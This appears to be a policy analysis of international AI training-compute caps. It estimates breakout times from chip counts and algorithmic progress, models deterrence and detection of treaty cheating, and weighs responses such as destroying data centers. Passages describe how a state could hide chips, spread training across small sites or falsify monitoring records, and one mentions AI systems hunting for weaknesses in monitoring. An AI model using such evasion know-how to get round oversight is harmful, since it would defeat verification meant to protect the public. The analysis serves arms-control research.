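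The IAEA, which inspects nuclear programs, also offers its members technical help with peaceful nuclear projects, and one study in Gartzke and Kroenig's collection finds that this help makes proliferation more likely. Anyone proposing to offer countries data centers or access to models in return for restraint on AI should take this finding seriously, particularly if the offer includes hardware.

Domestic politics restrained Sweden and, in a different way, Japan. Japan's nuclear industry depends on imported uranium and has powerful allies in government. After North Korea's test in 2006, industry officials opposed even considering a bomb because it might harm their reprocessing plans. AI companies that expect to profit from larger models would probably oppose restraint.

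Finally, many governments didn't want the bomb very much. Miller lists 28 states that had power reactors or were building them and never pursued weapons. Some, like Canada, had no enemy against whom a bomb would have helped. This lack of interest may be the most important restraint, and it probably carries over least to AI. A bomb is useful for little except deterring or threatening other countries. A more capable AI model could also earn money, treat diseases and run public services, so nearly every government would have some use for it.

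| Restraint | A country where it failed | What an AI equivalent would have to be |
|---|---|---|
| Alliance | France | A protector that could defend its ally against a forbidden AI system without having one |
| Sanctions | South Africa | A supply of chips or models that others can cut off and would restore for good behavior |
| Inspections | Iraq before 1991 | Monitoring that finds undeclared chips as well as checking declared ones |
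| Domestic opposition | India in 1998 | A powerful group at home that loses money or influence if the cap breaks |
| Low demand | Pakistan after its defeat in 1971 | Permitted models good enough that few governments want stronger ones |

The first row is the hardest to fill because no protector would have the forbidden system under a working cap. The guarantee would have to rest on something else, such as a promise to sabotage the cheater.

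The United States supplied a large share of the nuclear restraints, including security guarantees, fuel, sanctions and intelligence. Relying on one supplier made the restraints stronger in combination, but it also means a change in US policy could weaken several at once.

### Which states got to stay at the threshold

The record of latent states looks reassuring partly because other governments influenced which states became latent. The United States let Japan reprocess spent fuel and stopped South Korea and Taiwan from doing so. Exporters have refused enrichment technology to countries they distrust. The states that remained latent for decades were therefore disproportionately ones that other governments expected not to build weapons.

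Miller considers a similar objection to his own results, that the United States may have kept reactors away from dangerous countries. He finds only two clear attempts, against Libya and Iran, which both already had weapons programs, and only the one against Libya succeeded. That is a fair answer for power reactors, which suppliers have sold quite freely, but a weak one for enrichment and reprocessing technology, which official policy has aimed to keep from risky buyers since the 1970s.

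Counting breakouts per year of latency adds another bias. Suppose ten states reach the threshold. Five want the bomb and each builds it after three years, while the other five don't want it and stay latent for forty years. The record then contains five breakouts in 215 years of latency, a rate of about 2 percent a year. The rate is low even though half the states built the bomb, because nearly all the years of latency came from states that didn't want it. It would be almost useless for predicting what a newcomer that wanted the bomb would do.

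States didn't divide neatly into those that wanted weapons and those that didn't, and some changed their minds, as Sweden did when it lost interest and India did as its interest grew. Outside pressure probably stopped some states that would otherwise have continued, most clearly Taiwan. The record therefore has some value despite selection effects, but because of them, the low rate of breakout among countries like Japan and the Netherlands can't simply be applied to the next states to reach the threshold.

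The United States and China would be at a compute cap because an agreement had stopped them on the way to more powerful AI, whereas the Netherlands stopped at the nuclear threshold because it only wanted reactor fuel. The closest nuclear counterparts to the United States and China are the 22 countries that built plants with a military purpose, ten of which got the bomb. Six of those ten had it before the NPT opened for signature in 1968, so the record under an agreement is better than the total suggests. Smaller countries that train AI at the cap mainly for their own hospitals and businesses may be more like the Netherlands, at least until a neighbor goes further.

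## How long it would take to exceed a training cap

Sweden and Taiwan spent years near the nuclear threshold, and the United States used that time to change their minds. Other governments would have far less time if a state could go from staying under an AI training cap to having a dangerous model in a few weeks. The length of the training run is easy to calculate, but most of the disagreement is about how long a state would need to work out what to train, which is much harder to estimate.

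### The training run

The length of a training run depends on its size and on the chips:

training time = target FLOP / (number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilization)

At 40 percent utilization, 1,000 H100s would need 29 days to perform 10^24 FLOP, and at 50 percent they would need 23. Utilization is the share of the chips' rated speed that goes into useful work. It is well below 100 percent because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Meta reported 38 to 43 percent when it trained Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model of 2024, so 40 percent is a realistic assumption. The estimates also assume that an H100's rated speed is about 10^15 FLOP per second. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* lists the chip's marketed performance as about 15,800, measured in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. Dividing by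 the usual 16 bits gives about 990 trillion operations per second.

| H100-equivalents | 10^24 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 10^28 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years | 79 years | 790 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 290 days | 8 years | 79 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 1 million | 42 minutes | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |

Meta's run, which used about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP on up to 16,384 H100s, provides a check on the formula. The formula gives 67 days, while the processor hours Meta reported come to about 78 days if all the chips ran throughout.

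Nobody knows how much training compute would be dangerous, and therefore which column of the table matters. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP, and the compute used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold each year. None of those models is superintelligent, so the dangerous level is presumably higher with present methods. MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP is at most a hundredth of what the largest developers already use for a training run.

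Training time depends almost entirely on the number of chips. Suppose a state with 100,000 H100s wants a model that takes 10^26 FLOP, and that it can continue training its best legal model without losing any of the earlier work. If the cap is 10^25 FLOP, the state has 26 days of training left. If the cap is ten times lower, the state has a little under 29. Lowering the cap adds less than three days, while halving the number of chips adds about a month.

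### Preparation and failed runs

A government that orders a larger model needs more data before training can start. Developers usually increase a model's weights and training data in about the same proportion, so a run with a hundred times the compute needs roughly ten times the weights and ten times the data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* mentions that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on good data, partly on practice tasks that a computer can score automatically.

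The engineers also have to keep a much larger cluster running. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3.1 405B, about one every three hours. A team that has trained only at MIRI's cap, perhaps on a thousand chips, won't have dealt with interruptions nearly that often.

The run may also produce a weaker model than expected. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many improvements that look good at small scale and stop working at large scale. Developers normally discover this by testing a method at increasing sizes, and a cap forbids the largest of these tests. If each attempt had an even chance of working, a state would need two attempts on average. With a million chips and a target of 10^27 FLOP, training would then take about two months instead of one. After the main run, the developers still have to teach the model to follow instructions,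 use tools and reason through long problems.

For an experienced laboratory, all this might add a few months, but a state can do much of it before deciding to break out. Collecting text, writing software for large clusters and building practice tasks break no limit on training compute, and outsiders couldn't tell whether a government was doing this work for commercial reasons or as a hedge. An agreement that restricts research, as MIRI's does, would ban some of this preparation. Under a cap alone, outsiders would have to assume that a capable state had finished most of it.

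### How much a model at the cap has already done

A state that has enriched uranium to 60 percent has done nearly all the work of reaching weapons grade, but a state that has trained a model with a hundredth of the target compute has done only 1 percent of the work.

A state with 100,000 H100s would need 29 days to train a model with 10^26 FLOP. Starting from a model already trained with 10^24 FLOP would save seven hours. In practice it may save nothing, because a model trained with a hundred times the compute would usually have about ten times as many weights, and developers generally train larger models from scratch.

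By this measure, an AI cap at a hundredth of the dangerous level leaves a state much further from its goal than a 60 percent limit on enrichment would. This is reassuring only when chips are scarce, because a state with enough chips to reach the dangerous level in three days could do the remaining 99 percent of the training in just under three days.

A FLOP count also leaves out what people learned while using the compute. A laboratory that trains at the cap already has the software, the staff and a record of what failed. Its legal models can write code and produce training text for their successors. Deleting a model's weights, as the September 2026 essay on copying the Iran deal suggests, would therefore add little to a cheater's training time unless the deleted model was already close to the dangerous level. The cheater would mainly lose the model's help with research.

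### Distillation and how far followers trail

Distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, can save a great deal of compute. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the original model's abilities with 40 percent fewer weights and took only 3 percent as much compute to train. A state that can query a strong model may nearly match it with a small fraction of the compute.

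However, distillation needs a teacher model, so it cannot give the student abilities that no model has yet. It only reduces the compute needed to reproduce existing ones. If governments set a cap below the present frontier and let people keep using today's strongest models, as MIRI proposes, developers could distill those models into new ones that stay under the cap. Legal models would then move towards the level of the strongest models of 2026. The first state to try to go beyond that level would have no teacher and would need the full amount of training compute. If it let outsiders use the resulting model, they could distill it too, so to keep its lead the state would have to hide the model as well as the project.

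The nearest Chinese company and the best downloadable models are six to eight months behind the American frontier, according to Scher and colleagues and the September 2026 essay. If training compute grows fivefold a year and methods improve threefold, the leaders' yearly progress is equivalent to a 15-fold increase in compute. A lag of six to eight months is then equivalent to a gap of about four to six times in compute, which a follower with enough chips could close in one larger training run.

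These lags describe how fast a company can follow someone who has already succeeded. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) points out that the follower knows the goal can be reached, often learns something about how, and can use the leader's model to make training data. The first state to break out would have none of these advantages. Six to eight months is therefore a better guide to how soon a second state would match a known breakout than to how long the first would take. Even then, it applies only if the second state has comparable chips.

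### Better methods under a fixed cap

If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, it falls 27-fold in three years. A model that needed 10^26 FLOP at the start would then need about 3.7 × 10^24. The training run would take 26 hours instead of 29 days on 100,000 chips, or three and a half months instead of eight years on 1,000 chips. After a little over four years, the model would need less than 10^24 FLOP, so training it under a cap set at that level would no longer be a breakout.

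The threefold figure comes from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues, who compared 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. The compute needed for the same performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). That interval is equivalent to a gain of between a little under twofold and a little over sixfold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reached a similar number using the price of running models. The price of achieving a given benchmark score had fallen five- to tenfold a year, or about threefold after allowing for cheaper hardware and competition between sellers. In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed that the gain was about fourfold a year, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026).

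Newer estimates are higher. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and colleagues used their main method to estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. They also looked directly for models that matched an older one with less compute, and found yearly reductions from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold. They call this check "quite unreliable" because they had so few models to compare.

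MIRI's estimate is the highest. It covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes the training that developers do after the main run. For each level of a widely used index of AI ability, MIRI fitted a line through the models that set a new record for reaching that level with the least training compute. The compute needed fell by a median of 16-fold a year and a weighted average of nearly 60-fold. Results for individual levels ranged from twofold to about 30,000-fold, and several of the lines are based on only two or three models.

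A reader of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that the result depended on two models that used compute inefficiently, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, since any later model would look efficient beside them. When the author removed both, the average fell to 44-fold and the median did not change. The reader withdrew that claim but still thought the method overstated progress, partly because developers increasingly tune their models to score well on tests. Asked for a forecast, the reader expected reaching a certain level of capability to take about 13 times less compute a year later, which is still well above threefold. The author's overall guess for the following year was 20-fold, with an 80 percent interval from twofold to 200-fold.

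| Yearly fall in compute | Source of the figure | FLOP needed after three years for what once took 10^26 | Time on 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2-fold | *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (discussed below) | 9 × 10^24 | 9 months |
| 3-fold | *The Price of Progress* | 3.7 × 10^24 | 3.5 months |
| 6-fold | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 4.6 × 10^23 | 13 days |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI's best guess, with a range of 2 to 50 | 10^23 | 3 days |
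| 20-fold | MIRI's overall guess | 1.3 × 10^22 | 9 hours |

In the last row, even the 16 chips that MIRI's agreement would let anyone keep without monitoring could finish the training run in just over three weeks. At threefold a year, they would need 18 years.

The high estimates measure catching up, which includes what a follower gains from distilling and imitating a stronger model. They are the right estimates for predicting how soon many states could reproduce the models of 2026 on modest hardware. The lower estimates are probably a better guide for a model stronger than any that exists, because its developer would have no stronger model to distill or imitate.

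A cap might also slow algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) compared old and new methods by training small models and found that the advantage of the newer methods grew with the size of the run. The transformer was about 6 times as efficient as its predecessor at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolated to 10^23 FLOP, the results imply a total efficiency gain of about 3,400-fold over a decade. At 10^16 FLOP, methods may have improved only 20-fold over the same period, less than hardware did. If so, much of the progress came from a few ideas that became more useful as developers built bigger models, and developers who can't build bigger models will see less of it.

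This evidence comes from tiny experiments, which Gundlach and colleagues had to extrapolate across about five powers of ten. Epoch AI adds that models improved a good deal in the past year without much more training compute, probably because of better data, which a cap doesn't stop anyone from improving. Methods that look unremarkable under the cap may also work much better in a run a hundred times larger, so a state that broke out could gain more than its extra compute alone would suggest, though it wouldn't know beforehand which methods would improve.

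Better training methods are one reason the planners behind Plan A want to finish within a few decades. Astral Codex Ten explains that once a university-sized cluster is enough to train a dangerous AI, no agreement can work without trust, since anyone might be hiding a few machines.

### AI systems that do the research

All these rates come from a period when people did most of the research. If AI systems take over that work, methods could improve much faster. A training cap wouldn't prevent this, because models already trained could still write code and plan experiments.

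A 2026 report by the Institute for Progress (IFP) in Washington collects evidence on both sides. Anthropic's models now clearly beat people at speeding up the training of an AI model, given the same amount of time. In an open-ended safety project lasting five to seven days, they improved performance by 97 percent, compared with 23 percent for two human researchers. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect their research to be fully automated by 2028. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, made a simple forecast in which more than 99 percent of AI research tasks are automated by 2032.

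There is little evidence that this has made AI as a whole improve faster. Anthropic's tests suggest that progress sped up with its Mythos models, while Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speedup as of August 2026. Epoch AI has less of a stake in the answer, but its tests can detect a speedup only after the resulting models are released, so they don't rule out one that began this summer. IFP also acknowledges that full automation may only maintain the current rate of progress if each improvement is harder to find than the last.

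Researchers often reduce this question to one number, the returns to research. If doubling all the research done so far doubles the efficiency of AI software, the returns are one. When AI does the research, each gain helps produce the next, so progress accelerates if the returns are above one and slows down if they are below. Published estimates fall on both sides of one. In its newsletter, Epoch AI argues that earlier studies made acceleration look less likely than it is by assuming too little past progress, and more likely by ignoring how much of that progress needed larger training runs. Epoch AI leans against a dramatic acceleration, but still gives something like a 15 percent chance to a 100,000-fold gain in software efficiency within a year.

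As long as a cap holds, the need for larger runs should limit research. That limit would end for a state on the day it broke out, because it could then use both automated researchers and all its chips.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) presents a small model of these ideas. The pace of research equals the productivity of the best available AI multiplied by the square root of the compute devoted to research, so four times the compute only doubles the pace. Productivity rises tenfold between an AI that can do a programmer's job and one that outperforms top human experts at everything. At full speed, and with compute doubling every six months, the first half of that stretch takes about 15 months and the second half about three. The tenfold rise and the square root are assumptions, so the result isn't evidence that the second half would really go that fast. If they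 are roughly right, a ceiling at the halfway point would leave only about three months of full-speed development, even though half the stretch remained.

### Breaking out in the open

A state that breaks out openly can use every chip on its territory. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* estimates that an American national project buying chips on the scale the whole country now does would have about 27 million H100-equivalents, enough for about 3 × 10^29 FLOP in 100 days. That estimate assumes about three times as much useful work per chip as the table above. Even at the table's rate, the project could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in under three hours and one of 10^28 in eleven days.

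A real project would be slower to start because the chips sit in many buildings, which belong to different companies and lack fast enough connections to work as one machine. Epoch AI treats the supply of electricity as a separate problem. Still, the training run would be a minor part of breakout time for the United States and for any state that an agreement allowed to build up chips on a similar scale. Under Plan A, the stock would also keep growing, to the 10,000-fold increase by 2040 that worries Davidson.

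### Breaking out in secret

A covert project can use only the chips it managed to hide. Astral Codex Ten describes the scenario Plan A is meant to survive, in which China hides 1.5 percent of its compute when the deal begins and uses it to build the most dangerous military AI it can. The planners calculate that the project would need "somewhere north of a decade" to reach an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage.

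The planners' other figures for the hidden stock vary. In one branch of the scenario, China's secret project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, out of some 200 million worldwide. In the discussion under *Additional research for Plan A*, a reader quotes the planners' estimate that a well-run effort, begun a year before the deal, could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute. The median was 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before accounting for the chance of detection.

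With 500,000 chips, a training run of 10^26 FLOP takes six days and one of 10^27 takes two months. Training a model at today's scale can therefore take up very little of the planners' decade. Most of the decade must go to research, or to training runs far larger than any so far.

The scenario's deal takes full effect in 2030, about a year before the racing companies would otherwise have built superintelligence. Some readers did not understand why a secret project was estimated to need more than ten years for that last year of work, especially when Plan A makes companies publish their methods.

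The main reason, which one of the planners gives in the discussion under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, is that the project would have about a thirtieth of the compute that the leading laboratories had before the deal. The AI Futures Project's rule is that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion five times faster, so a thirtieth of the compute would make it about eleven times slower. A year of work would then take eleven years, which is close to the published figure, although the planners' actual model has many more parts. If research speed instead grows with the square root of compute, as in *Prizes, Shared Hazard*, the same work would take five and a half years, so switching between these two plausible guesses halves the estimate.

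Published methods would further shorten the time needed to exceed the cap. The planners accept this, so their plan slows new algorithms and gets most of its progress from extra chips, which a secret project can't get from published research. It is doubtful that governments could hold back algorithms so selectively for ten years. A reader also asked what would stop the project from rediscovering the methods that everyone else had agreed to leave alone. The only obvious obstacle is its small supply of chips and staff.

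The project's starting point may matter more than how many chips it has. If the deal began when the leaders were halfway through the stretch described in *Prizes, Shared Hazard*, with three months of work left, a project with a thirtieth of their compute would need about 16 months to do that work. *Additional research for Plan A* also considers covert projects much more worrying if the deal begins deep into an intelligence explosion, though it acknowledges that members of the team had different intuitions about the whole subject.

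A surprise discovery could also make the estimate wrong. A common guess is that a human brain performs about 10^15 operations per second, roughly as many as one H100. Someone who learned how to make a chip learn as efficiently as a person would have plenty of compute with 500,000 such chips. The planners answer that people have long tried and failed to copy the brain's methods, and that sudden breakthroughs that need little hardware have been rare.

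A covert project on smuggled chips very likely couldn't keep pace with the open projects, as Kokotajlo argues in the interview published by Rodriguez and Cox. But it would eventually pass them if it kept going, because under Plan A the open projects stop in the mid-2030s at the level of top human experts.

The planners estimate about a 10 percent chance that a covert project reaches the level of top experts undetected before 2040, and about a 50 percent chance that the deal collapses or badly degrades by then. By these estimates, a breakout with declared chips after a collapse deserves more attention than one with hidden chips.

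### Breakout times by starting position

The table below gives rough breakout times for a model that takes 10^27 FLOP to train with the methods available when the cap begins. It uses the same chip speed and utilization as before and assumes one run succeeds. It adds four months of preparation and post-training for a state with experienced laboratories and twelve for a state without them. Both periods are guesses. The last column assumes the state waits three years while methods improve threefold each year and its chip stock stays the same.

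| Starting position | Training time at the start | Breakout time at the start | Breakout time after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced, 1 million declared chips | 29 days | 5 months | 4 months |
| Experienced, 500,000 hidden chips | 2 months | 6 months | 4 months |
| Experienced, 100,000 declared chips | 290 days | 14 months | 4 to 5 months |
| Inexperienced, 100,000 declared chips | 290 days | 22 months | 12 months |
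| Experienced, 10,000 hidden chips | 8 years | 8 years | 7 to 8 months |
| Inexperienced, 1,000 hidden chips | 79 years | 80 years | 4 years |

These times assume the state already knows what to train. The second row has the same number of chips as Plan A's covert project, which the planners expect to need more than a decade because it would still have to do the research. With the same hardware, a state could therefore be six months or more than ten years from the target, and inspectors couldn't tell which, even from a complete count of its chips.

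## Whether a breakout would be detected and answered in time

Other governments can answer a breakout in time if detecting it and responding to it take less time in total than the cheater needs to gain a dangerous lead (the breakout time). An agreement can therefore be safe with a short breakout time if detection and response are fast enough. But the breakout time is likely to shrink while the agreement lasts, so a detection system that was fast enough when governments signed may be too slow a few years later.

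### A lead that buys less time each year

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this problem for two countries that agree to pause AI development when one is six months behind the other. If the leader stops and the follower secretly continues, the follower needs 12 months to catch up.

It takes that long because most of the follower's progress comes from copying, and there is less left to copy as the gap closes. Suppose the follower starts 100 units behind and, for simplicity, that its own research runs at a constant speed. At first it gains about 17 units a month, 13 of them from copying the leader. At that pace it would catch up in six months. Instead, after six months it is still about 31 units behind and gaining only 7 or 8 a month, so it needs another six months.

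Gan took the six and twelve months from the AI Futures Project's estimates as inputs to the model, and calculated that they imply copying accounts for 81 percent of the follower's initial progress. Gan then used the model to calculate how the twelve months change during a pause in which both countries stop improving their AI systems but keep installing chips. As in *Prizes, Shared Hazard*, the stock of chips doubles every six months, and four times the compute doubles the speed of research. A follower that waits a year before cheating starts from the same position with four times the compute, so its own research runs twice as fast. It then needs 8.6 months to catch up, or 5.7 if it waits two years.

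The gap between the two countries' models stays the same throughout the pause, so comparing the models would show no change. Inspectors who typically take ten months to find a secret project would give the leading country enough warning of one begun at the start of the pause, but they would find one begun a year later only after it had caught up.

### What deters the follower

Gan then asked whether both countries would choose to keep the agreement. He assigned the same values to both countries: 2.5 if both keep to the pause, 3.2 for a country that cheats while the other does nothing, 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 for a country that waits while the other cheats. If the leader discovers the cheating in time, it restarts its own program and the two race. The leader would carry out its threat to restart because racing is worth more to it (1.0) than waiting (0.6).

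A country that cheats therefore gains 0.7 if nobody finds out in time and loses 1.5 if somebody does. Because the possible loss is about twice the possible gain, a 32 percent chance of timely detection is enough to make cheating no better than complying:

(0.32 × 1.0) + (0.68 × 3.2) = 2.5

Deterrence depends on whether a breakout would be detected and answered in time. At the start of the pause, inspectors have 12 months to find a secret program, so a detection chance of about 3.2 percent each month is enough to deter one. After two years, they have less than six months and need a chance of about 6.7 percent each month.

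The participation condition is that monitoring must not lower either country's payoff by more than the agreement raises it. Each country's payoff is 1.5 higher under mutual restraint than in a race. In Gan's example, each percentage point of monthly detection probability lowers that payoff by 0.27, so neither country will accept more than about 5.6 points. At that rate, it takes 6.9 months to reach a 32 percent chance of detection. The agreement can therefore work only while the follower needs at least 6.9 months to catch up, which is true until month 18.9.

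| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Monthly chance of detection needed | Value of the agreement after monitoring costs (a race is worth 1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 3.2 percent | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 3.7 percent | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 4.5 percent | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 5.4 percent | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 6.7 percent | 0.70 |

By month 24 the countries could still buy enough monitoring to deter cheating, but they would rather race than pay for it.

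The result is very sensitive to the price of monitoring. At half the price, the agreement can last until month 31.8. By then, so little of the example's 36-month pause remains that a cheater could no longer catch up before the leader restarts on schedule. At double the price, the countries never sign, because they would need a window of 13.8 months and don't have one even on the first day. The last workable date also falls from month 18.9 to month 10.9 if the leader needs two months to restart its program.

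Deterrence in this sense is weaker than most governments would want. A follower that cheats anyway, through miscalculation or because it values winning more than the model assumes, succeeds 68 percent of the time. Reducing that success rate to 10 percent at the start of the pause would take about six times as much monitoring and cost each country about 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the agreement.

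Whether the threat to restart is believable also depends on how dangerous a race would be. The values above assume a 40 percent chance of catastrophe if both countries race. In the AI Futures Project's more pessimistic scenario, the chance is 80 percent, and the leader would rather let the follower cheat than join such a race. Its threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research during the pause have made racing less deadly. At the standard price of monitoring, the agreement then works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If a race carries only a 28 percent risk, the threat is believable from the start, but the agreement is worth so little that the countries stop paying for monitoring almost immediately.

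One way to extend the agreement is to require both countries to do the same amount of safety research and to verify that they do. This makes the pause safer, so both countries have more to lose by ending it, which moves the last workable date from month 18.9 to month 25.5.

### How far to trust the dates

Gan acknowledges that no evidence supports the values he gave to survival and control, and the monitoring cost is also invented. Month 18.9 is therefore an illustration, not a forecast of how long a treaty would last. Gan also assumes that every finding is true and public. If there were false alarms, the leader might restart the race even though nobody had cheated.

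If the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits out the whole 36 months, the follower passes the level at which the leader stopped. It then has nobody to copy, and its own research runs at only 13 percent of the leader's pace. The leader restarts on schedule and is still first to build AI that outperforms top human experts, in month 39.6. Cheating therefore benefits this follower only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because the follower could use it to attack the leader's computer networks.

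How fast chips accumulate also matters. Gan assumes that countries quadruple their compute every year. Plan A's pause begins in 2035, when the world's compute is growing only about 1.3- to 2-fold a year, according to the supplement that Forethought quotes. At that rate, the catch-up time would shrink much more slowly, although Plan A's pause is also much longer, at five years.

The most reliable result is that the time left to answer cheating shrinks each year if a pause lets chips accumulate and a follower's research speeds up as it gets more chips. In Gan's model, the catch-up time would stop falling if nobody added chips during the pause. This supports Davidson's proposal to halt the construction of data centers and chip factories.

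### What inspectors can see

Gan treats monitoring as a single probability of detection. But a government could cheat with declared or hidden chips, and inspectors would detect the two kinds of cheating in different ways.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, sort the verification measures in eight proposed agreements by purpose. Some are meant to prevent violations in monitored buildings, some to ensure that new chips go only to those buildings, and the rest to find undeclared chips. Most proposals concentrate on monitored buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could enforce the rules there, because in the worst case they can cut the power to a whole site. They also think governments could track new chips or halt production, because only a handful of factories make the chips. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the amount of compute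 needed for a violation falls.

Researchers have made a good deal of progress on checking declared chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a timestamped digital fingerprint of all data that enters or leaves a data center. Inspectors can later ask the operator to show that its declared work matches the fingerprints. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a similar design, in which inspectors check a random sample of records on isolated computers so that they don't have to repeat all the work or remove confidential information. Astral Codex Ten expects the equipment for Plan A to take one or two years to develop. The interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* estimates the cost at less than ten billion dollars at first, and then 0.1 to 1 percent of the price of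 each new data center.

None of this finds a data center that inspectors don't know about. Epoch AI, using public sources and looking only for large sites, has located the buildings that hold about 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. It could name the owners of 15.7 million, or 78 percent, as Koopmanschap and Barten report. About 1.1 million of the others are in China, and smaller companies and unknown buyers own the remaining 3.4 million. Governments with sales records, inspectors and the power to demand declarations should do much better, but Plan A's estimate of 98.5 percent assumes a very large improvement.

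Detection depends most on a data center's size. Satellites can reliably find data centers that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. Smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings, employ fewer people and leave fewer records. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate of about 500 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, few enough for inspectors to visit them all. But it also cites a 1.6-fold yearly improvement in chips' computing per watt. If this continued for three years, a site drawing the same power could do about four times as much computing.

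Inspectors would rely more on human sources to find smaller sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates spies, leaks, whistleblowers and interviews as highly feasible ways to look for secret projects, and estimates that they could be ready in under a year. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) considers a project spread over many small sites, which MIRI's proposed agreement had prohibited without providing a good way to detect. MIRI has since tightened the rule on which groups of chips their owners must register. It now thinks such a project would need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one, and expects that somebody would report it.

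Governments could also combine hidden and declared chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes a cheater that does forbidden research at a small secret site, then uses the results to train a model at a large, monitored site, because training takes far more compute than the research. Inspectors might miss the research but could still catch the training.

A government that cheats faces a partial tradeoff between speed and secrecy. It can break out quickly by misusing declared chips, but inspectors are already on site. A hidden project may escape notice for years, but it has so few chips that the planners expect slow progress for more than a decade. The most dangerous project would be small enough to hide and still fast enough to matter, and such a project becomes more likely as training methods improve.

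Kokotajlo argues that people who fear this combination should worry even more about a world without an agreement. If a hidden project with a tiny share of the world's chips could build superintelligence in two years, the largest companies could presumably do it in a few months. He also suggests letting the open projects advance just fast enough to stay ahead of any hidden one. This would give governments some protection against a project they never found, but they would have to guess how fast it was moving, and it would probably be copying whatever the open projects published.

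### Destroying the chips

In Gan's model, the leader responds to cheating by restarting the race. Under Plan A, a government could also respond by destroying the cheater's data centers, which the planners call mutually assured compute destruction. This is meant to deal with the overhang of chips. If the deal collapsed, destroying the new data centers would return the world's compute to roughly its level before the deal.

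The planners propose two ways to do this, and Kokotajlo recommends using both. Manufacturers would build in locks like the ones Finke mentions, so that new chips stopped working unless they regularly received a code from the rival country. Each country would also build its new data centers near its rival, for example American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. If the deal failed, Chinese troops could seize the American sites. The staff would probably wreck the chips first to keep China from using them, but the United States would lose them either way. Kokotajlo thinks such a seizure would be much less likely to start a world war than firing missiles at data centers outside Washington.

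Davidson has three objections. The first is that governments might take too long to detect cheating, because an intelligence explosion could be over in days once a country has spent several years adding chips. The second is that even if a rival acted halfway through, the cheater could already have copied its model weights and new methods to somewhere safe, which would give it a head start in rebuilding. Third, Davidson doubts that any monitoring system would hold up if a government used millions of AI systems, each as able as a human expert, to look for weaknesses in it. He suggests building all AI systems to refuse such work.

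Kokotajlo replies that under Plan A, data centers that do AI research would publish records of their activity in real time, so detection wouldn't depend on monthly inspections. Anyone could read the records, including rival companies with a strong interest in catching each other. This should greatly shorten the time to detect a breakout when the records are accurate, but it doesn't fully answer Davidson's worry about a government that has found a way to falsify them.

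Davidson's second objection is that destroying the data centers could also take too long. A cheater would prepare before breaking the deal. It might secretly disable the locks on its chips, disrupt its rival's armed forces and fly in troops to defend its sites. The planners' use of two methods helps because the cheater would have to defeat both. Davidson would also forbid each country from keeping any forces in or near the countries that host its data centers.

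His third objection, and the one that concerns him most, is that a government able to destroy a cheater's chips might decide not to, for fear of retaliation. Nuclear deterrence keeps the United States from attacking Russia because Russia would retaliate. By the same logic, China wouldn't destroy American data centers because the United States would then destroy China's. Governments do sometimes attack to stop a dangerous program, as Israel and the United States did in Iran, but neither had to sacrifice its own nuclear plants to do it.

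Forethought argues that the rival would have to destroy the cheater's chip factories as well as its data centers, along with the robots that could build new factories, because otherwise the cheater could soon replace what it had lost. By the late 2030s, these targets would make up most of the physical economy in both countries. Nvidia has already persuaded the American government to lift export controls on its chips, and Davidson expects the pressure against destroying an economy to be vastly greater.

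Kokotajlo agrees that the cost would be enormous but considers this an advantage, because it would keep governments from threatening destruction over disputes such as tariffs. They would save it for a rival they thought was about to take over the world or lose control of its AI, and would handle lesser risks through ordinary diplomacy.

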